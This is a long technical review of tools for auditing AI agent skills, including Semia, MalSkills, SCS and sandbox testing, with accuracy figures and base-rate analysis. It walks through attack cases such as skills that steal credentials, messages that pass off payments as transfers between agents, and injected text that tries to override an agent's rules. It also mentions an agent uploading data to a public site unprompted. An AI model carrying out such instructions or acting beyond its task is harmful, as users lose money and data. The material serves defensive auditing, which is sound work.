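The first rule marks a value as tainted, meaning an attacker may be able to influence it, if it came from an address that no fact labels as trusted. Call c1 reads v from such an address, so v is tainted. The second rule flags any blockchain write that takes in a tainted value without human approval. Call c2 takes in v, and no fact records an approval gate on action a, so the engine reports c2. Whoever controls the feed can influence what the user's agent signs.

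A separate rule, for missing human gates, also fires here. It matches any high-privilege call in an action with no human approval. Wen and colleagues describe this check as a search for paths from attacker-controlled input, but the published rule doesn't check whether an attacker can influence the input.

Real skills usually have more steps between the source and the dangerous call. Semia handles these by chaining flows: if a value can reach b, and b can reach c, then the value can reach c. Semia assumes that every input to a call affects every output. It also assumes that the result of one action can reach any other action, because earlier results stay in the context of the agent's model. These assumptions will sometimes connect unrelated values, but they make the engine less likely to miss a real path.

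Semia has eleven rules, including ones that flag a secret that reaches an untrusted address, a dangerous call that runs only under a condition, and a call that contradicts one of the author's claims, such as a file write in a skill described as read-only.

### How Semia checks the translation

A model can easily get the facts wrong. Semia therefore treats each translation as a proposal, which it checks in a loop:

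1. A program joins the skill's Markdown files into one document and splits it into units, such as paragraphs, lists and configuration fields.
2. The model proposes a set of facts.
3. A structure check confirms that the facts declare every name they use, that every value a call takes in has a source, and that every annotation belongs to something that exists. If a check fails, the model gets a description of the fault and tries again.
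4. If the structure is sound, a program that doesn't use a language model turns the facts back into English. Semia then measures what the translation lost:

   distance = 1 − (source units covered by the English version / all source units)

5. If the distance is below a set threshold, Semia accepts the facts. Otherwise it discards them and asks the model for a new version, without hints. Wen and colleagues found that this worked faster than pointing the model towards a particular correction.

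The loop runs at most five times. Every skill in the labelled test sample passed within that limit.

Wen and colleagues give two faulty translations of the exchange-rate skill. One omits `call_output(c1, body, v)`. The second call still takes v as input, but no fact gives v a source, so the structure check rejects the translation. The model is told that v has no source, and its next proposal restores the missing fact. Without that fact, the engine couldn't have marked v as tainted.

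The other faulty translation contains only the network read. It is internally consistent, so it passes the structure check. But its English version describes fetching a rate and leaves out signing a transaction, so the distance is too large and Semia rejects it. If Semia had accepted it, neither rule would have fired and the skill would have looked safe.

The distance check should work well on a skill as short as this one. In a skill with 200 units, though, losing the one that describes a payment adds only 0.005 to the distance, because every unit counts equally. The paper doesn't give the threshold, so it is unclear whether Semia would detect the loss. The distance also measures only what is lost. If the model invents an approval gate and attaches it to a real action, the translation can still cover every unit and pass the structure check.

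### The wallet skill

Clawnads is a real skill that connects an agent to a network of other agents and gives it a cryptocurrency wallet. Its instructions tell the agent to read and answer every message from the others, including requests for money. They also require the operator's approval for transfers to outside wallets, but describe transfers between agents as instant. A malicious message could therefore present a payment as a transfer between agents, and the agent might send the money without asking anyone.

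VirusTotal classed the skill as benign, and nobody had reported it on GitHub. Wen and colleagues then had a language model review it directly, twice. The first run reported with medium confidence that instant transfers might be a problem, because server limits were the only safeguard. The second reported that the agent reads untrusted messages, but it treated autonomous trading within the limits as intentional and no longer reported the missing approval. Results also changed between runs in the repeated scans described in the previous section.

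Semia's translation recorded a signing call, with no approval gate, in an action that an outside event can trigger. Both rules from the exchange-rate example fired. Each finding included the path from the trigger to the signing call, so an auditor could compare it with the text.

The model's second answer had some merit, though, because a limit that the server enforces caps the loss no matter how badly the agent is deceived. Semia's missing-gate rule counts only human approval as a gate, not such limits. Wen and colleagues argue that automatic gates don't constrain a model that an attacker has already misled. This argument is convincing when the limit is only a sentence in the instructions, but much less so when a server enforces it. Semia's rule for secrets does accept a list of permitted destinations as a gate. An auditor who gets a missing-gate finding should therefore ask what enforces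 any other limit and how much an attacker could take within it.

Conversely, Semia accepts an approval gate if the instructions describe one, whether or not anything enforces it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. ClawHub's *Clawnads*, the skill's registry page, similarly warns that the skill's document recommends operator approval for outgoing transfers, but users have to make sure that their agent enforces it. A gate fact also records only the action and the type of gate, not what the user sees, so a careless translation could count an irrelevant confirmation as human approval.

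### What the engine takes on trust

Both invoice skills send an API key to a web address, which Semia's rule for secrets reports unless the address is trusted or the action has a suitable gate. If the honest skill's address is labeled "trusted" and its twin's isn't, that one difference is enough for the rule to separate them correctly.

However, the label comes from the model's translation, and the structure check doesn't verify it. The rule flags both skills if the model labels neither address, and passes both if the model also labels the stranger's server because the twin's instructions call it "the accounting endpoint". The auditor should therefore take the trusted addresses from the accounting service's own documentation and remove any such labels that the model added. The fixed rules then only need to trace the key to its destination.

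### What the 541 skills tested

Wen and colleagues evaluated Semia on a length-balanced sample of 541 skills, drawn from the 10,853 that VirusTotal had finished scanning. Two of the researchers independently labelled each skill without seeing Semia's output, then resolved their disagreements together. This expert audit, mentioned earlier, found risks in 301 skills and none in the other 240. ClawScan, ClawHub's built-in scanner, had covered 524 of the 541.

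| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semia | 84.5% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 22.5% |
| ClawScan | 73.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% | about 24% |
| VirusTotal | 89.1% | 13.6% | 23.6% | about 2% |

The false-positive rates can be calculated from the other results. Semia flagged 54 of the 240 clean skills, ClawScan about 56 of 233, and VirusTotal about 5 of 240. Semia found far more of the risky skills than ClawScan did, with a similar false-positive rate.

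Wen and colleagues also tested how much the translation contributes. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Semia uses, reached an F1 of 70.7% when it judged the skills directly. A single translation followed by the fixed rules raised F1 to 86.6%, and adding the checking loop raised it to 90.6%.

The direct judge's score is worse than it looks. Because 55.6% of the sample was risky, a reviewer that flagged every skill would have an F1 of 71.5%. The comparison with Semia may be somewhat unfair to the judge, though. The labels follow eleven categories of risk that Wen and colleagues defined, and Semia has one rule for each, but the paper doesn't state whether the judge received those definitions. If the judge didn't receive them, some of its errors may only reflect a different definition of risk.

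The same problem affects the whole evaluation. The people who wrote the rules also decided the correct answers, and they designed the fact language around a collection that included the test skills. Their labels agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that two people applied the categories similarly. Reviewers with another definition of risk might have labelled many of the skills differently.

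Most of Semia's correct reports and false alarms also come from one rule, which flags skills that lack a human approval gate. Of the 301 risky skills, 278 lacked a gate. Semia correctly reported this in 270 of them, so the rule alone gives a recall of about 90% across all 301. The rule caused 46 of the 54 false alarms. Many were for skills that post a message or add a calendar event, where the labellers thought approval was unnecessary.

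A "risky" skill isn't necessarily malicious. Of the 477 risks the labellers recorded, only 12 fall into the four categories closest to malice: obfuscated code, dormant payloads, hardcoded control addresses and contradicted claims. Most of the others only make a skill exploitable. Semia found all 12, but that is too few to show how well it detects malicious authors.

This also explains VirusTotal's low recall, because a wallet skill without an approval gate is not malware. When VirusTotal did flag a skill, the labellers usually found a risk in it too. The test shows that a clean antivirus result doesn't rule out these weaknesses, but not that Semia could replace VirusTotal for recognising known malware.

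The 17 vulnerabilities that Wen and colleagues confirmed by hand are better evidence that Semia finds real problems. OpenClaw's maintainers also confirmed all 17, and neither VirusTotal nor ClawScan had flagged any of the skills. One skill was a password manager that promised to keep raw passwords out of the chat, but its instructions left three ways for the agent to see them. Another claimed to contain only instructions and run no commands, but came with installation scripts that changed files on the user's machine.

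Semia reported at least one critical risk in more than half of the 13,728 skills. Wen and colleagues don't state how many of those they examined to find the 17, so an auditor can't use the result to estimate how often a Semia finding is exploitable.

### Correct rules on incomplete facts

Datalog treats anything missing from the facts as false. The effect of a translation error therefore depends on which fact is wrong:

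- If the translation leaves out a dangerous call, the engine can't report it.
- If it leaves out an approval gate, the engine raises a false alarm.
- If it adds a gate that isn't in the skill, the engine stays silent about a real danger.

The rules work correctly in all three cases. A clean result proves only that the recorded facts contain no path the rules forbid, so the skill itself may still contain one.

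Semia missed 15 of the 477 recorded risks, and Wen and colleagues trace all 15 misses to outside services whose interfaces were not part of the translated document. If a skill passes a value to such a service, the facts may not show what happens to it next. Wen and colleagues also warn that deliberately misleading prose can make the model drop facts without breaking the structure. Scripts may also be left out. The paper describes the preparation step as joining Markdown files, so an auditor should check that the translator received the package's code too.

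*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often individual facts are wrong in a similar system called SCS, which Wen and colleagues didn't do for theirs. In SCS, a model translates each instruction into Python-like statements that may use only a short list of functions, for actions such as reading a file or sending data to an address. A program rejects invalid statements, connects the rest to the package's scripts, and follows data through both. Fixed rules then make almost all the security judgements. The exception is an apparent attempt to override the agent's safety rules, where a model decides whether the text is a real instruction or only a quotation or explanation.

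To test the translation, Zhao and colleagues took one random instruction from each of 400 ClawHub skills. Two people wrote down what each translation had to include and what it must not add. A translation counted as correct only if it included the required operations, invented none, took its file names and addresses from the text, kept the connections between steps, and produced nothing for a step with no relevant operation. The five models tested each translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of the instructions correctly.

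An accuracy of 94% is good for one instruction, but a skill usually has many. If each translation had an independent 94% chance of being correct, a skill with 20 instructions would have only a 29% chance of being translated without an error. Many errors would be harmless, since only some instructions matter for security. But many instructions are only explanations that should produce no facts, so accuracy on dangerous instructions could be lower than 94%. The published results don't report that accuracy separately.

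SCS seems to depend less on the choice of model than tools in which a model makes the judgement do. On 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, its F1 ranged from 85.2% to 89.0% across the five models, while that of Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard ranged from 67.0% to 88.7%. But AI-Infra-Guard's low score came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. With the other four, the two systems had nearly the same average, 87.2% for SCS and 86.9% for AI-Infra-Guard. In this test, fixed rules helped most when the model was weak. Even with fixed rules, SCS wrongly flagged about 24% of the benign skills.

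### MalSkills: fixed extraction, then a model's judgement

*Elementary, My Dear Watson* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents MalSkills, which also turns a package into a structured description but uses a language model to help make the final decision. MalSkills looks for malicious skills, whereas Semia mostly finds exploitable ones.

Wang and colleagues begin with a skill that is supposed to help with remote-access problems. Its SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a package of diagnostic data. A configuration file contains an upload address and a command that copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into the package. A script then sends the package to that address. Each file could belong to an ordinary support tool, so a reviewer can see the theft only by considering the files together.

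MalSkills makes the connection in three stages:

1. It extracts sensitive operations, such as reading a file or contacting a server. A library of 2,665 fixed rules covers ten programming languages, and a model looks for operations that the rules don't recognise, including those described in prose.
2. It builds a graph of the files, the operations, and the paths, addresses and data that the operations use. Program analysis traces values through Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. A model fills in connections that the analysis can't recover, for example when a prompt's "API key" and a script's `token` are the same thing.
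3. It compares the graph with known patterns of malicious behaviour, such as a credential that flows to an outside server. A model then reviews the relevant part of the graph, including behaviour that matches no pattern.

When the model keeps finding the same kind of operation, MalSkills can turn it into a new fixed rule after testing it on other packages. This should gradually reduce the number of model calls.

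The test set had 100 malicious skills recovered from ClawHub's archive and 100 popular benign ones. MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious skills and flagged 5 of the benign ones, for an F1 of 0.93. Cisco's scanner came second with 0.88. MalSkills mainly missed skills that did harm through their documentation, for example by advising a download from another site. The ClawHavoc campaign relied on the same kind of deception.

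Wang and colleagues then removed one part of MalSkills at a time:

| Version | Malicious caught (of 100) | Benign flagged (of 100) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92 | 5 | 0.93 |
| No fixed rules for extraction | 27 | 0 | 0.43 |
| No model for extraction | 91 | 5 | 0.93 |
| No fixed patterns for the decision | 92 | 5 | 0.93 |
| No model for the decision | 82 | 49 | 0.71 |

In this test, MalSkills needed fixed rules to extract the operations and a model to judge them, the opposite of Semia's division of labour. The difference probably comes from what each system is designed to detect. A rule can define a missing approval gate fairly well once the facts are in place. Malice depends on whether an operation fits the skill's purpose, and without a model MalSkills flagged almost half of the benign skills. A model might still be useful for extraction, because the malicious samples came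 from publicly reported campaigns and the fixed rules might do worse on attacks written mainly in prose.

The results depend on which model makes the judgement. Wang and colleagues tested five models and measured F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.93. Zhao and colleagues later tested MalSkills against SCS and got much worse results. Recall averaged 93.7%, but precision was 61.8% and F1 was 74.2%, which implies that MalSkills flagged about 60% of the benign skills.

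With Claude Sonnet 4.6, MalSkills flagged 14% of the benign skills in Wang and colleagues' test and about 74% in Zhao and colleagues' later one, so a different choice of models can't explain the gap. The two tests used different benign skills, and the teams may have used different settings or counted uncertain verdicts differently. Zhao and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system. Neither false-positive rate reliably predicts what an auditor would see on other packages.

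Wang and colleagues also ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, or 0.4%, far below the 5% of benign skills it flagged in the first test. The popular skills in that test may do more than a typical skill and so give the system more to flag. The researchers reviewed 100 of the 620 and confirmed 76 as malicious. If that share holds for the rest, about 470 of the 620 are malicious. How many malicious skills MalSkills missed is unknown, because nobody examined a sample of the skills it passed.

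### Running Semia on a package

The public version of Semia has no model of its own, so the user's agent writes the facts. A fixed program prepares the text, runs the rules and links every finding to a line in the source. The 97.7% recall came from a version that used Claude Opus 4.6, so it may not apply to an agent that runs on another model.

ClawHub's *Semia for OpenClaw* distributes the tool as a skill and warns the agent to treat all text in the audited skill as hostile. That warning isn't enough, so the agent that writes the facts needs the same restricted permissions as any other model reviewer.

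The auditor should also translate the package several times and compare the facts as well as the findings. Wen and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0, but they don't report how often repeated translations agreed. Translating to facts has an advantage over asking a model for a verdict, because the auditor can trace a disagreement between runs to a specific fact, such as an approval gate that only one run recorded, and settle it by reading the relevant line. Gates, trusted addresses, sanitised values and permissions to use a secret deserve the closest check because they can stop a rule from firing. The auditor should find the sentence behind each of these facts and save the accepted facts with the report, so that others can rerun the rules on them.

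Semia can also propose repairs. It traces a finding to its cause and has a model rewrite SKILL.md, either by changing the faulty text or by adding a security constraint. Adding a line that tells the agent to ask for approval may clear the missing-gate finding on the next scan. This protects the user only if the agent follows that line, so for a payment or a deletion the auditor should look for a control outside the skill, such as a confirmation that the payment service requires.

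## Running the extension in a sandbox and weighing what it does

An auditor can run the skill to test whether a promised safeguard, such as an approval gate, works. In a sandbox run, an agent uses the skill in an isolated environment with dummy data while other programs record what happens.

In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a skill called oura-briefing in a sandbox. Its documentation said that a clean-up script would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. Relying on that statement, the model reviewer skill-vetter rated the skill normal, with a confidence of 0.95. The researchers put decoy files in the clean-up folder and gave an agent an ordinary task. The script deleted the files even though no one had confirmed the deletion. The files survived in a matching run without the skill, and a repeat of the test gave the same result.

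A careful reader could have caught this fault, because the script contains a deletion command and no confirmation check. Running the extension matters more when the evidence isn't in the files, for example because the package downloads code or the harm depends on how an agent interprets a sentence. It can also show what encoded code does when the auditor can't decode it.

### Setting up the run

1. Create a disposable container or virtual machine with limits on its running time, memory and network access. Give the skill an ordinary user account, and keep a read-only copy of its original files.
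2. Add realistic dummy data. The invoice skills need a folder of made-up invoices and a fake API key.
3. Start recording system calls and network traffic, and take a snapshot of the files.
4. Install the skill, have an agent load it in the usual way, and make an ordinary request, such as sending this month's totals to the accounting service.
5. Take a second snapshot of the files and compare it with the first.
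6. Repeat the request from the same starting state without the skill.

Zhao and colleagues check their scanner's findings with sandbox runs and plant different fake credentials in each run. If one of these credentials appears in an outgoing request, they know which skill and which run leaked it. They have an agent use the skill because running its scripts alone would miss any behavior that begins with an instruction in SKILL.md.

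A system call is a request that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to an address. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records these calls from outside the agent because the agent's own log is incomplete. If an agent runs a script that reads the user's SSH keys and uploads them, the log shows one command but not which files the script read or which server it contacted. *AgentSpy*'s fixed rules over system calls detected four of the five attack categories tested and raised no false alarms in 50 runs, though 50 runs can't rule out a false-positive rate of a few percent.

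If the sandbox has no network connection, a skill that downloads its harmful code will fail, but an open connection would let malware do damage. The auditor can let the agent reach its model provider, redirect other requests to a server that only records them, and supply a requested download after inspecting it. If the traffic is encrypted, the record may show the destination but not the content.

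The run without the skill shows what the agent does by itself. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. An auditor who saw such an upload during a skill test might blame the skill. When Li, Ying and colleagues removed this comparison run from their system, its average false-positive rate rose from 3.24% to 10%.

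The auditor also has to check that the agent used the skill at all, because a clean record from a run in which the agent ignored the skill is no evidence about the skill. Bühler and colleagues found that agents ignored the supplied skills' guidance in 17% of the tasks that they solved in all three attempts.

### Reaching the suspicious code

Ordinary requests rarely trigger hidden behaviour. When Li, Ying and colleagues ran skills without first searching their files for suspicious operations, they caught only 8% of the malicious skills in one benchmark and 4% in another. Their full system caught 96% and 95%. It searches the files first, designs a task that should reach the suspicious operations, and adds only the file, credential or service that each operation seems to need. The percentages suggest small samples, so the exact rates are uncertain.

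One skill, Mission Control, advertised a read-only monitoring dashboard. It also had an optional setup script that made a shared log folder writable by every user of the machine. The script needed a log folder, so the researchers created one before running it, and the change appeared in the record.

A run also needs enough time. Yang et al. completed 5,629 runs, each limited to 120 seconds, of agents with malicious skill files, and confirmed that the harmful command had executed in only one. They attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox. The agents were not being cautious, since they typically announced that they would run the command and then ran out of time.

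### Observed, blocked, or never tried

A record of a sandbox run should distinguish an action that happened, an action that something stopped, and an instruction that nobody carried out. For the malicious invoice skill, the evidence might look like this:

| Grade | What the records show | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Action observed | The fake API key leaves in a request to the stranger's address | The skill sends the key to that address |
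| Action blocked | A script tries to connect to the address, and the sandbox refuses the connection | The skill tries to contact the address, but what it would have sent may be unknown |
| Instruction never tried | SKILL.md or a script contains the address, but no system call tries to reach it | The package contains the instruction, but the run doesn't show whether it works |

Studies use the word "blocked" differently. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a skill called report-brief-sync, which claimed to summarise report notes. The agent read its instructions and scripts, recognised the malicious logic and refused to run it, and the record contained no network request. The study labels this outcome "harmful blocked", but under the grades in the table it is an instruction never tried. The skill is still malicious, and only the agent's judgement prevented the harm.

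A clean run is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues call a finding refuted only if the agent reached the suspicious operation, the monitoring was complete, and the predicted harm didn't occur. If the agent refused, ran out of time or never reached the operation, they call the finding inconclusive. They don't treat a failure to reproduce the behaviour as evidence that the skill is benign.

System calls also can't reveal an attack that only changes what the agent tells the user, such as a skill that biases its recommendations, so the auditor has to record the agent's answers too. Guo and colleagues, who ran generated skills in a sandbox before admitting them to MalSkillBench, relied mainly on a language model to judge attacks of this kind. About 14% of the 3,757 malicious skills they generated never showed their intended behaviour. Some of these were probably badly built, but an auditor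 who sees no malicious behaviour in a run can't tell whether an attack is broken or dormant.

Even an observed action doesn't prove malice, because the honest invoice skill also sends its fake key to an outside address. The auditor still has to apply the destination test.

### 700 skills and three layers of evidence

*The Devil Wears Markdown*, by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, measures how much sandbox evidence adds to reading. The researchers collected 700 skills:

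- 200 malicious and 100 benign skills from MalSkillBench
- 200 malicious skills from a collection published by the software company Datadog
- 200 skills from a public list called Awesome Agent Skills, which the researchers counted as benign without checking them

They developed their rules and thresholds on 560 skills and held back another 140, 80 malicious and 60 benign, for the final test. Exact copies always went into the same group, but near-copies could be split between the two.

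The system has three layers. The static layer applies 58,674 regular expressions and YARA rules, taken from general-purpose malware tools, and records the severity of each match.

In the sandbox layer, Claude Opus 4.8 uses the skill in a container for up to 300 seconds. The prompt permits only safe local steps, such as setup checks and dry runs with dummy data, and the model must write down any dangerous step it skips and why. Other programs record system calls, network traffic and file changes, and fixed rules turn this evidence into a score from 0 to 100.

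In the reasoning layer, several language models read the skill and the evidence from the other layers, and look up known threats. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters plans the investigation and reaches the verdict, while smaller models with 8 billion parameters carry out the individual tasks.

The sandbox agent deliberately skips dangerous steps, so much of its evidence concerns instructions that were never run. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. To account for the skipped steps, the system multiplies these points by a factor for the quality of the evidence.

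| Evidence | Factor | Limit on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related remark with no source in the package | 0.45 | At most 25 |
| Weak supporting sign of intent | 0.50 | At most 25 |
| Unexecuted instruction with a poor source | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| Instruction traced to a particular file, command or path | 0.70 | None |
| Dangerous instruction traced to its source and safely blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
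| Action observed during the run | 1.00 | None |
| Observed action that several independent records support | 1.15 | None |

No pattern can score more than 100. The system combines the patterns as follows:

score = min(100, highest pattern score + 0.1 × sum of the other pattern scores + bonus)

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on how many independent groups of evidence there are, and it doesn't apply if the run directly showed malicious behaviour. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious.

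Suppose the sandbox agent warns that the malicious invoice skill might leak a key, which is a high-severity pattern. If nothing in the package supports the warning, it scores 45 points, which the limit reduces to 25. If the system traces the warning to a line in SKILL.md, it scores 70. A blocked instruction scores 85, and an observed transfer scores 100. The threshold of 35 mainly separates sourced claims from unsourced ones, and an instruction that nobody ran can easily exceed it. That is sensible in a sandbox that refuses to run dangerous steps, but Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test how other factors or limits would change the results.

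### The scanner comparison

The researchers compared their system with three open-source scanners on the 140 test skills. One of these, Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, looks for backdoors in ordinary software packages. The researchers tested Cisco's scanner with and without a language model.

| System | Malicious caught (of 80) | Recall | Benign flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 0.33 | 17 | 0.42 |
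| YARA | 73 | 0.91 | 49 | 0.72 |
| Cisco, default | 73 | 0.91 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco with an 8-billion-parameter model | 68 | 0.85 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Three-layer system | 68 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.89 |

A scanner that flagged all 140 skills would have an F1 of 0.73, slightly better than YARA or Cisco's scanner with the model. For YARA, the researchers counted a skill as malicious if it triggered at least 11 alerts, a cut-off they had chosen on the development skills. But benign test skills triggered 106 alerts on average and malicious ones only 60, so no cut-off on the number of alerts could have worked well.

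In the table, Cisco's scanner has lower recall with a model added. A change in the decision rule probably explains the drop, because the model can't delete static findings. The researchers counted any alert from the default scanner as a verdict of "malicious", but with the model they used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe. One malicious skill, emotion-bird, passed as safe despite several medium-severity findings, which would have been enough to catch it under the any-alert rule.

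In the comparison by Truong-Le and colleagues, the model probably caused the extra false alarms, but it was a small model, Qwen3 8B. Guo and colleagues got a very different result when they added GPT-5.4-mini to Cisco's scanner. Recall rose from 35.6% to 92.7% and F1 from 0.49 to 0.81, although the number of benign skills flagged also rose, from 384 to 1,465 out of 4,000. The effect of a model reviewer therefore depends on the model, the test set and the decision rule, and the first comparison doesn't show that model review in general makes a scanner worse.

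The same caution applies to the three-layer system's success. It raised 35 fewer false alarms than Cisco's scanner did with a model, at the same recall, but it used a much larger model for its decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in the sandbox. The researchers acknowledge that the system's design may not explain the difference.

### What each kind of evidence added

The researchers also ran the reasoning layer on the same 140 skills with different evidence. This comparison is fairer because the reasoning models stayed the same.

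| Evidence supplied | Malicious caught (of 80) | Benign flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and static evidence | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Content and both kinds of evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Static evidence alone lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.35. Truong-Le and colleagues say only that it made the detector conservative, but the system's design suggests why. The reasoning models start from the lines that the static rules flag, which are often harmless, and are instructed not to treat a sensitive operation as proof of malice. They may have found an innocent explanation for each flagged line and cleared the skill without closely examining a harmful sentence that no rule had flagged. This would explain why false alarms fell as well. It also supports the earlier advice to withhold other scanners'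 alerts during a model's first pass.

Sandbox evidence helped far more, though it isn't clear how much of the gain came from running the skills. Claude Opus 4.8 read each skill and listed the instructions it considered too dangerous to follow, so the reasoning layer received Opus's reading of the skill as well as the records of what happened. The study doesn't separate detections that relied on observed actions from those that relied on skipped instructions. Measuring the value of execution itself would require giving the reasoning layer Opus's reading of each skill without running the skill.

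The system caught five more malicious skills with both static and sandbox evidence than with sandbox evidence alone, and it missed none that sandbox evidence alone had caught. If static evidence had no effect and each of the five changes was equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about one time in 16. Adding static evidence plausibly helps, but the benefit is uncertain.

### A report that contradicts its verdict

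The full system flagged five benign skills, the same five it had flagged without static evidence. One of them, research-lookup, has a command in its documentation that downloads a vendor's installation script and runs it immediately. A script in the package also reads an API key for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to AI models, and sends the key to OpenRouter.

The system's verdict was "malware", with a score of 92 out of 100. Its report lists these findings, each with a confidence out of 100:

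- The sandbox run produced no evidence of malware, and its score of 27.5 was below the threshold of 35 (confidence 100).
- The installation command is a benign setup instruction (confidence 100).
- The installation command is a case of remote code execution (confidence 92).
- The script steals data by sending API keys to external servers (confidence 90).
- The alleged data theft is unconfirmed and needs further investigation (confidence 40).

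The report gives two opposite interpretations of the installation command, and the verdict matches the one with lower confidence. The final score equals that interpretation's confidence, so the system may have copied its most alarming finding. The two reassuring findings have the severity label "error", so a program that counted errors would count them against the skill.

An auditor can settle the data-theft finding by checking where the skill sends the key. The key appears to go to the service that issued it, which is normal. The installation command is a real risk, but it makes the skill exploitable rather than malicious.

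The system can refer a skill to a person if the verdict is still undecided after three rounds of investigation, but it referred none of the 140 test skills. An auditor who uses such a system needs a stricter rule, under which a person decides whenever a finding contradicts the verdict or two findings about the same line conflict.

### What the test leaves open

The benign labels are less reliable than the malicious ones. Two thirds of the benign skills in the corpus came from the Awesome Agent Skills list, and Truong-Le and colleagues didn't review them for security. If some of these skills are malicious, the system may have missed more attacks than the results show, and some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

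The study also didn't test skills whose authors adapt them to the system. Li, Ying and colleagues did test SkillSentry on malicious skills rewritten to get past scanners, and its average F1 was 93%, compared with 96% on ordinary benchmarks. But those rewrites changed the skills' text and structure, so the result doesn't show how well a sandbox would handle a skill that behaves differently when it detects one.

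*The Devil Wears Markdown* ran each skill in the sandbox only once. On a second run, the sandbox agent might try different steps, and the reasoning models might interpret even the same evidence differently, so it is unknown how many of the 140 verdicts would change.

A single run can also miss behaviour that needs a trigger, and the test may understate this problem. Half of the malicious skills in the corpus came from MalSkillBench. Guo and colleagues admitted most of that benchmark's skills only after their harmful behaviour appeared in a sandbox, which would have excluded many attacks whose triggers rarely occur in one. If a package will handle money or credentials, an auditor should run it with several different requests and settings, list every suspicious operation that no run reached, and judge those operations by reading the code.

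## False alarms, disagreement between scanners and the rarity of malicious packages

In the test of the three-layer system, 80 of the 140 skills were malicious. In a public registry the share is usually well below 1%, so nearly all the skills a scanner checks are benign, and even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real detections.

### How rare malicious skills are

Liu and colleagues made one of the most careful counts. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, SkillsMP and skills.rest, and narrowed the collection in three steps:

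1. They searched the scripts with fixed patterns, and the instructions with fixed patterns and GPT-5.2. This static triage flagged 4,287 skills.
2. They ran each flagged skill in a sandbox with fake credentials, three to five times with different inputs. In 762 cases they recorded at least one suspicious sign, such as a connection to an undocumented address.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the logs, code and documentation of those 762 skills. They confirmed a skill only if both rated it at least probably malicious, and 157 met that standard.

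| Stage | Skills remaining | Share that the reviewers confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| After static triage | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| After the sandbox | 762 | 20.6% |

Even after two automated stages, the reviewers confirmed only about one skill in five as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with security functions, such as penetration-testing utilities and credential managers.

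The true rate is probably higher than 0.16%, but it isn't clear by how much. Missed attacks made up 1.9% of the re-examined sample, and extrapolating from that adds about 78 skills and raises the rate to 0.24%. But an appendix to the paper calls the 93.2% with unfired triggers "dormant malware". If that label is right, about 4% of the whole collection is malicious. The label is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that suspicious patterns can't separate malice from ordinary functions, and legitimate programs also contain plenty of code that runs only under certain conditions.

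Two other estimates are also well below 1%. In the snapshot by Koc and colleagues, ClawHub's automated review marked 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) as malicious. The MalSkills scan of seven registries implies a similar share, if the 100 flagged skills its researchers reviewed were typical of all those flagged. Both estimates depend on detectors that may have missed attacks.

An average can also hide large differences between registries and over time. Of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 85 came from one publisher, and all 85 impersonated commercial brands. Without that publisher, the confirmed rate would be 0.07%. By contrast, Koi's first count during the ClawHavoc campaign came to 12% of the skills then on ClawHub.

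### What an alert is worth

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 200 are malicious. The table shows how the three-layer system and Cisco's default scanner would do there if they performed as they did in their shared test.

| | Recall 0.85, false-positive rate 5 in 60 | Recall 0.91, false-positive rate 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught | 170 | 182 |
| Malicious skills missed | 30 | 18 |
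| False alarms | about 8,300 | about 54,900 |
| Precision | 2.0% | 0.3% |

With the first check, a reviewer would open about 50 flagged skills for each malicious one. The second check catches 12 more malicious skills but raises about 46,600 more false alarms, or nearly 3,900 for each extra detection. In the original test, the two checks' recall looked similar, and the false alarms came from only 60 benign skills.

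The first check's precision depends strongly on the base rate. It would be about 30% if 4% of the skills were malicious, and 58% at the 12% that Koi found during ClawHavoc. The same scanner can therefore be very useful during a campaign and produce mostly false alarms a few months later.

A false-positive rate measured on 60 skills is also imprecise. Five false alarms in 60 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 18%, so the first check's precision in the registry could be from 5% down to 1%.

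At this base rate, a check with a recall of 0.85 can wrongly flag at most 0.17% of benign skills, or about one in 590, if at least half of its alerts are to be correct. To establish a rate that low with reasonable confidence, a tester would need to run the check on about 1,800 benign skills without a false alarm. Few of the tests described so far used that many.

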